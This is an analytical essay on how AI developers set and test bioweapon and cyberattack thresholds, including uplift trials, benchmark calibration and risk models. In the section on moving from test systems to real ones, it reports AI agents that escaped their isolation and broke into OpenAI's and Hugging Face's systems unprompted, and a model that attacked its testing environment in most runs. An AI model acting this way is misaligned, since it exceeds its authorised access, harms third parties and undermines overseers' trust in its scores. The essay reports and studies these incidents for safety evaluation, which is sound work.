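Every participant worked alone, whereas CB-1 covers groups as well as individuals. Suppose participants had formed random teams of five, and a team finished if it had one member who could assemble the DNA and one who could produce the virus. Based on how many people managed each task, about 40% of teams with models would have finished, compared with 38% of teams without. This estimate ignores anything teammates would teach each other, but even so, working in a team would have mattered far more than having a model.

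The trial provides very little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, who could make better use of a model's advice but might need less of it. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are scarce and researchers would have to decide what counts as success in original work. No laboratory trial with experts seems to have been published, though thresholds such as CB-2 depend on what trained teams can do.

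### How quickly the result ages

Righetti notes that developers released four new frontier models during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 in August, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 a few days before. Hong and colleagues published their results the following February, when Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026.

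How far the result still applies depends on what held the participants back. If the main obstacle was the models' mistakes about DNA, a model that makes fewer of them could help much more. Better models might make less difference if the participants mostly lacked experience at the bench or in using a model, at least until models can watch people work and correct them.

The people Parry and colleagues surveyed expected slow change. Once they knew the first trial's result, their median forecast was that 7% of participants with models would finish in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in a 2030 repeat. Their forecasts for the first trial had been too high, and they may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that AI test scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

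The result changed some people's views of the danger, but not by much. Parry and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after the trial, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a later trial with a fivefold uplift, in which 25% of participants with models finished and 5% of those without did, the group put the risk at 0.7%, about double their original estimate.

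Righetti also thinks the trial showed that current risk was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. But he doesn't think developers can wait for a positive trial before building safeguards, because good safeguards take months to develop. He would like laboratory trials about twice a year, with model-only tests for the releases in between.

Money may be less of an obstacle to running such trials than SecureBio's comparison suggested. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti puts the cost of creating VCT at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Staff were the scarcer resource, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year.

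The plan also assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds more uplift than expected, and that the extra risk in the meantime is tolerable. If people can download the model's weights, the trial would have to happen before release.

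## Whether cyberattack thresholds need a human in the test

Active Site's trial needed people because a language model can't use a pipette. A cyberattack happens mostly on computers, where an AI agent can do much of the work itself. The user may only have to choose a target and give an instruction. That would greatly shorten the two steps that concern the user, out of the five from a test score to catastrophic harm: from capability to useful help, and from help to success.

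In the earlier formula, p₁ = m × a + (1 − m) × r, a user's chance of success (p₁) depends on the model's own success rate (m), how often the user keeps its right answers (a) and how often the user makes up for its wrong ones (r). When an agent completes an attack, the user has no answer to accept or reject, so a is close to 1. A user without expertise can rarely fix a failed attack, so r is close to 0. The user's chance of success is then roughly m, if the user can get the agent running against a target like the one in the test.

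Passing such a test is also stronger evidence than passing a test of biological knowledge, because the agent has broken into a well-defended system. A fail is harder to interpret, since the agent may have lacked a tool or failed at only one step. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. His remark fits tests of attacks on computers better than question sets about viruses, where a pass is ambiguous and a fail is more useful.

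### Models that act and models that assist

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in an attack.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, with no human intervention, find flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working zero-day exploits for them. A zero-day exploit is a way to take advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second condition is that the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given "only a high level desired goal".

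Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by how much a model helps attackers. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches cyber uplift level 1 if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines the baseline for the framework's misuse levels as a world without generative AI.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Human user | Comparison |
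|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance through automation | None named | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no date |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out novel attacks from a general goal | None, or someone who supplies the goal | None |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Attackers of any kind | No generative AI |

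Google specifies "low to medium resourced actors" in its biological level but doesn't specify an attacker in its cyber level. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to specify the attacker in each scenario and to look for the bottlenecks where AI would help that attacker most. Without a specified attacker, it is hard to say what "sufficient uplift" would be.

OpenAI's High level still includes assistance. In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, High covers models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems and those that can "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions. Testing that kind of help properly would require a person for the model to assist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, raises the same problem with the framework's emphasis on automation, because models might greatly increase what human attackers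 can do before the models automate the work.

Biology also has a threshold for what a model can do on its own. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology by completing the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention, when connected to the right equipment. Testing for this wouldn't require a novice participant either.

### The same test under two frameworks

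ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit software flaws. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%. OpenAI classes GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and the other two as Critical. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* reports a score of 54.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with its guardrails off. The companies may have given their models different tools or amounts of time, so the 6.3-point gap between Carbon and GPT-6 Cyber may be little evidence that Carbon is more capable.

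OpenAI's definition includes the ability to develop exploits, so a score like Carbon's is evidence about part of the threshold itself. An assessor would still have to establish whether the model can find unreported flaws in many hardened systems without help, which is also a question about the model.

To decide whether a model reaches its uplift level, Google has to estimate who would use the model, what those people could do without generative AI, and how much more harm they would cause with it. In the notation used earlier for expected harm, OpenAI's Critical level can depend on m alone, whereas Google's level also depends on the baseline p₀, the number of attempts N and the harm from each success H.

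A model could therefore meet OpenAI's Critical definition without reaching Google's level if defenders used it to repair most of the flaws before attackers could exploit them. Conversely, a model that couldn't complete any attack alone might reach Google's level by making many moderately skilled attackers more effective.

Google's recent decisions depend on uplift. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack, an early warning below the critical level, but not "the levels of uplift required", according to the model card reproduced by ConductAtlas. Google reported that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon without safeguards was "approaching" the critical level, as thezvi quotes it in *Gemini 4 Argon*. That is a weaker statement than being unable to rule out that the model has reached the level. thezvi also complains that he often could not tell what the scores in Google's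 report meant. An uplift threshold makes this worse, since readers need both the score and Google's reasons for inferring an amount of help from it.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Performance on short tasks is weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a complete attack, in which an early mistake can stop everything that follows. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The institute has since tested whether models can combine such skills, using a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May.

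With only twenty attempts, the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The nine successes are better evidence that these models can complete the attack at all than that the newer version is better at it.

In a long attack, small gains in reliability also produce large gains in completion. If an attack had 32 equally hard and independent steps, a model would need a 96.3% success rate per step to finish 30% of attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.3), and 98.4% to finish 60%. A model with a 90% success rate per step would finish only about 3% of attempts, and would probably finish none in 10 tries. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures only illustrate how a model that can do most of the steps can still score near zero on a long task.

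When a threshold concerns how much a model helps people, a zero on an autonomous test is weak evidence that the model gives no uplift. A model that reliably completes 30 of the 32 steps but always fails the other two would never finish the test, yet someone who could do those two steps would succeed every time with its help. A zero may still be reassuring about novices who couldn't do the missing steps.

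The simulation leaves out active defenders, people who watch a network for intruders and try to stop them. If defenders had a 2% chance of noticing and ending the attack at each of its 32 steps, an attack that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time would succeed 31% of the time (0.6 × 0.98³²). With a 5% chance per step, the success rate would fall to 12%. The simulation gives an agent no reason to work quietly, but against defenders a quiet agent might do better than these estimates, and one that tried everything until something worked might do worse.

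A 12% success rate would still be alarming if the attacker could repeat the attack against a hundred organisations. In biology, a novice may lose weeks and a batch of materials to a failed attempt, but a failed cyberattack may use up only some computing time. The defenders of one network might learn from the failure, but the agent could move on to another network.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical

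On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, citing several days of internal tests and the views of experts. After more tests, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at this level.

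The automated evidence included ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that information about the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in one browser component. On this test, Astra took control of the software much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

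OpenAI then described expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. This is a different kind of evidence from a VCT score, because a virology question stands in for a problem someone might meet in a laboratory, while a working exploit for real software is itself something an attacker would want. If the flaws really were unknown, the model can't have memorised them.

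However, the evidence doesn't fully match the definition of Critical, which requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. In its summary of the experts' work, OpenAI named only one type of browser and one type of operating system. The definition also requires the model to work without human intervention, whereas OpenAI summarized its finding as Astra being able to work "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access. An expert who chose where to look, or restarted the model when it got stuck, would fit OpenAI's description but arguably not the definition. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how much the experts contributed.

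OpenAI also didn't cite a model carrying out a complete attack when given a general goal, which is the alternative condition. This doesn't undermine the classification, because meeting one condition is enough, but it leaves open whether someone with no skill could get a complete attack just by naming a target.

Some of the same doubts apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected security customers in November. Mehraj reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla, its developer, rated as high severity. The model had also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. These totals make it hard to believe that Astra's results were a fluke. But professionals produced them using a model,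 so they are better evidence that a model can help experts than that it can work alone.

OpenAI's conclusion about Astra seems more secure than its classification of ChatGPT agent as High in biology, for which it admitted having no definitive evidence. A trial with novices would have made little difference to the Astra decision, because the threshold isn't about novices. The main doubt is how far results from a few systems extend to many, and more tests of the model could reduce it. The definition may also change in the framework revision described in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

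### From test systems to real ones

Results on test systems can carry over to real ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cyber tests in 2026, the company's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to test their full abilities, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

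While working on ExploitGym, one of the standard tests, the agents broke into a real company that had not agreed to take part. But a single incident doesn't give a success rate, and the agents had OpenAI's computing resources and reduced safeguards, which an ordinary customer would not have. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion.

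Scores are also harder to interpret when models go outside their assigned task. OpenAI later built a simulated version of the test from its hardest tasks, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. If a model can find the answer by breaking into the testing system, its score may overstate the skill being tested, though the break-in is itself evidence of a worrying ability.

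Attackers have also used models against real targets. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents at every stage of cyber operations. It also warns that cyber risks are easy to overstate. These groups had skilled staff before they had AI, so their use of agents shows that models are useful in real operations, but not how much the models add or whether a beginner could do the same.

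### What attackers gain over existing tools

AI may help skilled attackers most by letting them carry out more attacks, rather than by raising the chance that each one succeeds. Suppose a team working by hand can attack five networks a month and breaks into half of them, or 2.5 on average. With an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, the team can attack a hundred networks a month and break into 30 on average. The uplift in the chance of success per attack is negative, even though the team breaks into twelve times as many networks.

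OpenAI's High level is about this kind of gain, since it refers to bottlenecks that prevent attackers from operating at scale. A test's success rate measures only part of that gain. An assessor would also need to know how much each attempt costs, how much supervision the agent needs, and how many suitable targets exist.

The baseline keeps changing too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies the constantly changing security landscape as a reason companies struggle to set clear thresholds. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so it doesn't have to revise the threshold whenever a competitor releases a model. But it also considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model could therefore provide a great deal of uplift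 measured against that baseline and still add little risk, because attackers already have something just as good.

### Whether novices can direct an agent

Besides typing an instruction, a novice needs access to a capable model, a way past its safeguards, a computer set up for the agent, and a target worth attacking. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After a break-in, the novice must also recognise what the agent has reached and turn it into money or damage without getting caught.

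The difficulty of getting an agent running against a suitable target can matter more than the agent's score. Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of attempts and novices without it succeed in 1%. If 90% of novices can get it running, their success rate is about 54% (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 1%). If only 20% can get the same agent running, the rate is about 13%.

A trial could measure this directly by giving some novices an agent and others only ordinary tools, asking both groups to break into a practice network, and running the agent alone on the same network. It would be much easier to run than Active Site's trial, because participants would need no laboratory and a computer could record how far each got. Researchers could also repeat it with each new model. It would be most useful if participants had to set up the agent and choose an approach themselves, since those steps might be much of what a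 novice finds difficult.

### How much harm follows

Even a reliable measure of novices' success would not show how much harm they would do. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, leaving fewer for attackers to exploit. Mozilla has already begun releasing fixes for the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found. Google cites the potential for automated defence as a reason not to recommend even stricter protection for the weights of models at its cyber level.

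Zhang notes that defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one way in. An early poll of experts suggested that AI may favour attackers in the short term. Organisations can also take months to install a patch after it becomes available, and some old equipment never gets one.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* takes a fairly relaxed view of misuse when the developer keeps control of the model, because small incidents will probably come to light before large ones, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This reasoning is plausible for crime by many independent amateurs, but less reassuring for a patient group that uses a model to find one serious flaw and keeps it secret, because the group would still have the exploit after the model was withdrawn.

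## Whether test scores can be calibrated against measured uplift

Developers could estimate a new model's uplift from its test score if they knew how much uplift had accompanied that score in the past. SecureBio proposes running a few large trials with people, finding which tests have results that rise and fall with the uplift in those trials, and then using those tests on later models. It calls such results "correlates of uplift".

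### How medicine validates a marker

SecureBio adapted the term from vaccine research, where "correlates of protection" are easily measured features of the immune response, such as antibody levels, that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine works. Measuring antibodies is much quicker than waiting to see who falls ill. Medical researchers use the term "surrogate marker" for a measurement that stands in for an outcome.

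A correlation among patients does not justify relying on a marker. People with more antibodies might fall ill less often only because they are healthier in general, in which case a vaccine could raise antibody levels without protecting anyone. Researchers therefore need trials in which a treatment changed the marker and the outcome changed as predicted. They need such trials for several treatments, because a marker that works for one vaccine may fail for another that protects people by a different route.

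With AI, the model corresponds to the treatment, its test score to the marker, and uplift to the outcome. Each model therefore provides only one pair of numbers, however many people take part in the trial. Active Site's laboratory trial had 153 participants but provides at most one pair, and it isn't clear which score belongs in it, since participants could choose among models from three companies. A trial designed for calibration would give each group a single model.

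### Three models and a straight line

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a formula for the calibration:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and the weights β are estimated from models already tested with people. A developer could put a new version's scores into the formula and run another human trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a preset level. Vaccaro and colleagues would use different benchmarks for biology and cyberattacks.

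A hypothetical example with one benchmark shows how much data it would take to calibrate test scores against uplift. Researchers have measured the uplift people get from three models, and a fourth model has just come out.

| Invented model | Score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1.3 |
| B | 40% | 1.5 |
| C | 50% | 2.0 |
| D | 70% | Unknown |

The straight line that best fits the first three models is U = 0.2 + 0.035 × score, which predicts an uplift of 2.65 for D. The line accounts for 94% of the variation in uplift among those three models, but the standard 95% prediction interval for D runs from −1.1 to 6.4. Uplift is a ratio and can't be negative, so these data rule out only values above 6.4. The interval is wide because D's score is well outside the range of the others, and because a line can fit any two points exactly, leaving only the third to estimate how far models deviate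 from the line.

Extra assumptions narrow the interval, but not enough to show whether D is below a limit on acceptable uplift. If the relationship is a straight line and each measured ratio has a standard error of 0.3, the interval for D is 1.4 to 3.9, which extends well below and well above the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic set for Claude Opus 4.

The relationship may also be nonlinear. A smooth curve through all three points predicts 3.9 for D, while a curve that levels off after C predicts 2.0. If people without a model already score 45% on the trial's task, the ratio can't exceed 2.2, so the straight line's prediction is impossible. SecureBio is more worried about a sudden jump. Coding agents became far more useful once they were good enough for real work, and SecureBio thinks it may be impossible to know in advance where such a point lies in biology.

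More models would reduce the margin of error. At 70%, it would fall from 1.3 to about 0.4 with nine models spaced evenly from 30% to 70% and the same standard error for each ratio. But developers most need predictions for models that score higher than any before, and those will usually be outside the range again. Adding benchmarks to the formula makes the shortage of models a bigger problem, because a formula with three weights can fit almost any three models perfectly, even if the benchmarks are unrelated to uplift.

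### What the existing trials can supply

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine sets of results from published trials on harmful tasks. Four have no uplift ratio, and data are available only for OpenAI's trial of GPT-4. The list includes two results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on plans for acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic first reported a ratio of 2.1, then 1.5 in a later comparison with newer models. If both figures are for the same model, no single test score could have predicted both. The gap between them is three times the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the later comparison.

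Newer models tend to do better on nearly every test, so if uplift also rises with each generation, a mathematics test might predict uplift as well as a virology test does. That prediction could fail for a model trained unusually heavily on mathematics.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the marker deliberately, as a vaccine trial does. They could give one group of novices an ordinary model and another group a version with much of its virology knowledge removed, the kind of "unlearning" WMDP was designed for. If uplift fell along with the virology score while the mathematics score stayed the same, there would be much stronger evidence that the virology score is a correlate of uplift. The experiment would also provide a second pair of virology score and measured uplift without waiting for a new model.

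Even a test score that correlates well with uplift might stop predicting it once decisions depend on the score. SecureBio points out that a company could suppress a model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the capability itself continued to grow. A formula based on earlier models would then underestimate uplift.

The most promising part of SecureBio's proposal would use records of what participants asked and what the models told them, rather than total scores. If one model's advice led participants to make a common mistake and another's helped them avoid it, researchers could check whether the two models also score differently on a benchmark question about the same method. If no such question exists, they could write one. A reader of the essay suggested searching Active Site's records for failures caused by wrong advice, then checking whether newer models would answer better.

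This would turn a single trial into hundreds of small comparisons, using real questions from novices. It would realistically estimate how often a model is right, but it wouldn't show how often novices follow right answers or recover from wrong ones. Also, a participant given better advice in the first week would have asked different questions in the second.

Calibration matters most when a trial finds little uplift. If a trial finds a lot, a more capable successor presumably provides at least as much, so the developer can focus on whether the model's safeguards work.

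### Defining the threshold by a trial

Researchers can't calibrate test scores against uplift until they agree on what counts as uplift. Gupta and colleagues designed their trial of an Amazon model mainly to demonstrate a definition. Their "threshold exceedance criteria" specify in advance who takes part, what attack they plan, and which results count. The trial found material uplift only in radiological plans.

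Gupta and colleagues exclude people with no relevant training because they could not act on the model's guidance, and people with a relevant degree because they could supposedly plan an attack without it. The second exclusion conflicts with the view of many biosecurity experts, who worry most about people who are already skilled. The planned attack must aim to cause at least 100 casualties, and for most weapons the plan must run from acquiring materials to deployment.

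The main criterion is material uplift, a significant gain of at least a tenth of a measure's scale in both of the trial's comparisons. Gupta and colleagues declare the whole threshold exceeded only if the model also meets three other criteria. Experts must rate at least a tenth of a sample of its instruction as expert-level, more than 70% of the plans made with it must have involved practical scientific instruction, and the plans must be likely enough to succeed.

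The rule for material uplift can easily miss an effect of the size it is meant to detect. Suppose the true gain on one measure is exactly a tenth of the scale in both comparisons. Each estimate would fall below that threshold about half the time by chance. If the comparisons were independent, both estimates would reach it only a quarter of the time, even before the significance test. The true figure is probably a little higher because the comparisons share some participants, and a model could pass on any of several measures. Still, a finding of no material uplift is weak evidence that the uplift is small. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following such a finding with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data show that the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance.

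For the last criterion, Gupta and colleagues took their cut-offs from databases of past plots and thefts. They compared these cut-offs with experts' estimates of the chance that a plan made with the model would succeed in delivering a weapon or, in the nuclear case, smuggled material.

| Domain | Cut-off from past cases | Experts' estimate | Exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% (214 of 387 plots) | 11% | No |
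| Biological | 26% (23 of 89 plots) | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 7% (3 of 42 plots) | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 17% (4 of 23 thefts or transfers) | 8% | No |

This method sets the lowest cut-off for the type of attack that has failed most often. The radiological plans easily exceeded the radiological cut-off, but they would have fallen short of the biological one. The estimates also don't measure uplift, because Gupta and colleagues don't subtract the chance of success for plans made with only the internet.

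The table gives the lower of two estimates, one from technical experts and one from experts in terrorist operations. For mass casualties from a biological attack, the technical experts estimated 2.6% and the operational experts 19.6%. The result was below the 4% cut-off only because the table used the lower estimate. One reason to use it is that an attack has to succeed both technically and operationally, but a more cautious developer might have used the average.

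The framework doesn't convert test scores into uplift, but it does show how hard it is to find a marker of uplift. In each of the four domains, between 96% and 98% of plans involved practical instruction, so that share could not distinguish the domain with material uplift from the others. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, and expect to adjust the scoring and cut-offs as models improve. The trial also produced 6,829 conversations with the model, which researchers could use in the way SecureBio suggests.

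### Tests built from the steps of an attack

A test might track uplift better if its designers started from what an attacker has to do. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) divide a biological attack into broad categories of activity, such as producing an agent, then divide each category into elements and each element into specific tasks. For every task they list the queries an attacker might have, and they plan to turn each query into one or more prompts for a model.

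They argue that an average over unconnected questions can hide a dangerous ability. On a test with 25 questions on each of four tasks, a model that gets every question right on one task and none on the others scores 25%, and so does a model that gets about six right on each. Only the first model could guide someone through a whole task. The average can also overstate the danger, because a model that scores 90% may still lack the one step that an attacker can't learn elsewhere.

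The framework also covers some things that biology tests usually omit. Ackerman and colleagues allow for attackers of different ability, because a small group of extremists would ask more basic questions than a state programme would. They also include secrecy, the choice of target and the decision to attempt an attack at all. Access to a model might make people more confident of success and so increase the number of attempts, which few other tests account for.

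Ackerman and colleagues aim for prompts that ordinary search tools can't answer, which gives some indirect information about the baseline, as VCT's design does. But they use "uplift" to mean how far a model outperforms another information tool, with no user involved, so a high score wouldn't show whether a novice could ask the right questions and use the answers.

Scoring each stage separately helps calibration mainly because each score can be compared with people's results at the same stage. Ackerman and Behlendorf also worked on the trial by Gupta and colleagues, in which experts graded each stage of a plan separately. Each model could then provide several pairs of test scores and human results instead of one, though the pairs wouldn't be independent because the same people wrote every stage. The first version of the framework covers only bacteria, so it can't yet be matched with Active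 Site's work on a virus.

### Multiplying probabilities along the pathway

Risk modelers attempt the whole inference from benchmark score to harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate expected harm by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They calculate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities that each step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. They then estimate how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each of the four quantities.

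They have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks but intend it for all the systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. These also include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. They cite the Code as among the frameworks that emphasise systematic modelling of potential harms. A benchmark score would be only one input to such a risk model.

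The other inputs come mostly from judgement. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the estimates had these sources:

| Estimate | Source |
|---|---|
| Risk with little or no AI | Threat intelligence and past cases, with one expert reviewing each model |
| Effect of AI on some quantities | A panel of nine cybersecurity experts |
| Effect of AI on other quantities | Language models acting as experts, with one human expert looking for implausible values |
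| Total risk | Repeated calculation with values drawn from the ranges that the estimators gave |

Experts can estimate how likely an attacker would be to complete a step of an attack using a model that solves benchmark problems up to a certain difficulty. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used this method with Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They told the experts that a criminal group without AI would succeed in creating malware 25% of the time. The experts estimated that this would rise to 30–35% with the models available at the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

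Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what they were being asked. The experts had worked in two groups, which disagreed sharply about how much uplift to infer from the same scores. One group thought that many criminals have limited skills and would benefit greatly from a model that could solve hard technical problems. The other thought that the exercises were too tidy to be much evidence about real malware, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. On the second-easiest exercise, final estimates ranged from 35% to 45% in the first group and from 27% to 28% in the second.

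Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises of this kind won't resolve the disagreement, and recommend tests closer to real attacks, including uplift trials. The disagreement grows when a risk model multiplies its estimates together. Suppose a model has five steps, and experts disagree only about whether AI raises the probability of each by a factor of 1.1 or 1.2. The overall chance of success then rises by a factor of 1.6 or 2.5. If they have the same disagreement about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, total harm rises by a factor of 2.1 or 4.3.

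The calculation also leaves out some connections between the quantities. For example, it doesn't yet account for the possibility that more people would attempt an attack if success became more likely. For simplicity, the methodology currently avoids benchmarks made up of many small questions, such as multiple-choice tests. That would rule out most of the tests that developers use for biological weapons, including VCT.

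Most risk models in biology start further along the pathway. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti, starts from a result that a trial could measure. If AI enabled an additional 10% of people with science degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and design a worrying plan of attack, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. GovAI's web page for the report gives a smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

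These figures are rough because they are based on historical cases, forecasts and experts' opinions, but they still help in interpreting trials. In Active Site's trial, the interval for the gain in completion rates extended up to 6.9 percentage points, for a virus generally considered easier to make than influenza. The trial therefore provides some evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not meet Righetti's condition for novices. A VCT score could provide such evidence only with another estimate connecting it to the number of people who succeed.

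For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters how the risk of a human-caused epidemic would change if models reached certain levels on performance tests. Each answer combines all five steps from score to harm, so when two forecasters disagree, a reader can't tell which step they disagree about. Risk models show which step it is. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose going further and deriving the definition of uplift from an explicit risk model.

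### Wording thresholds around what developers measure

A developer could avoid calibration by changing the threshold to match the test. It could promise safeguards for any model that scores above a stated level on a named benchmark, instead of for a model that "significantly" helps novices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks for something close to this. It gives only partial credit to a framework that names LAB-Bench and WMDP as tests but doesn't state which scores would lead to safeguards.

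The possible wordings differ in what evidence would settle them.

| Threshold | Evidence needed | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps novices to make a weapon | No agreed test | How much help is significant |
| The model improves novices' written plans by a tenth of the scale | A trial with people | Whether better plans lead to successful attacks |
| The model beats the expert average on VCT | VCT scores | Whether novices gain anything |

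With the last wording, anyone with access to the model and the questions could check the developer's claim, and the developer couldn't explain away a high score after seeing it. But the threshold would no longer describe anything people fear. A model could cross it without helping anyone, or stay below it and still help novices in ways the benchmark doesn't cover. The developer would also have a direct incentive to keep scores low.

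Benchmark thresholds also go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets limits on benchmark scores and finds that some models were already close to its chemistry limit, without much effort to draw out their abilities. It warns that multiple-choice questions imitate real threats poorly and that such limits may be obsolete within months. For instance, a threshold set at the expert average on VCT would no longer separate new models, and the benchmark provides no basis for choosing a specific higher score.

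Developers could instead keep defining the threshold by how much a model helps novices, and state separately which test score will lead them to add safeguards. They might say, "We will add these safeguards when a model beats specialists on this test, because we will then be unable to rule out that it helps novices." OpenAI's indicative thresholds and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already work somewhat like this. Outsiders could check such a promise, and the developer would not have to claim to have measured uplift. If a later trial showed that the score was a poor guide to uplift, the developer could change the score and keep the threshold.
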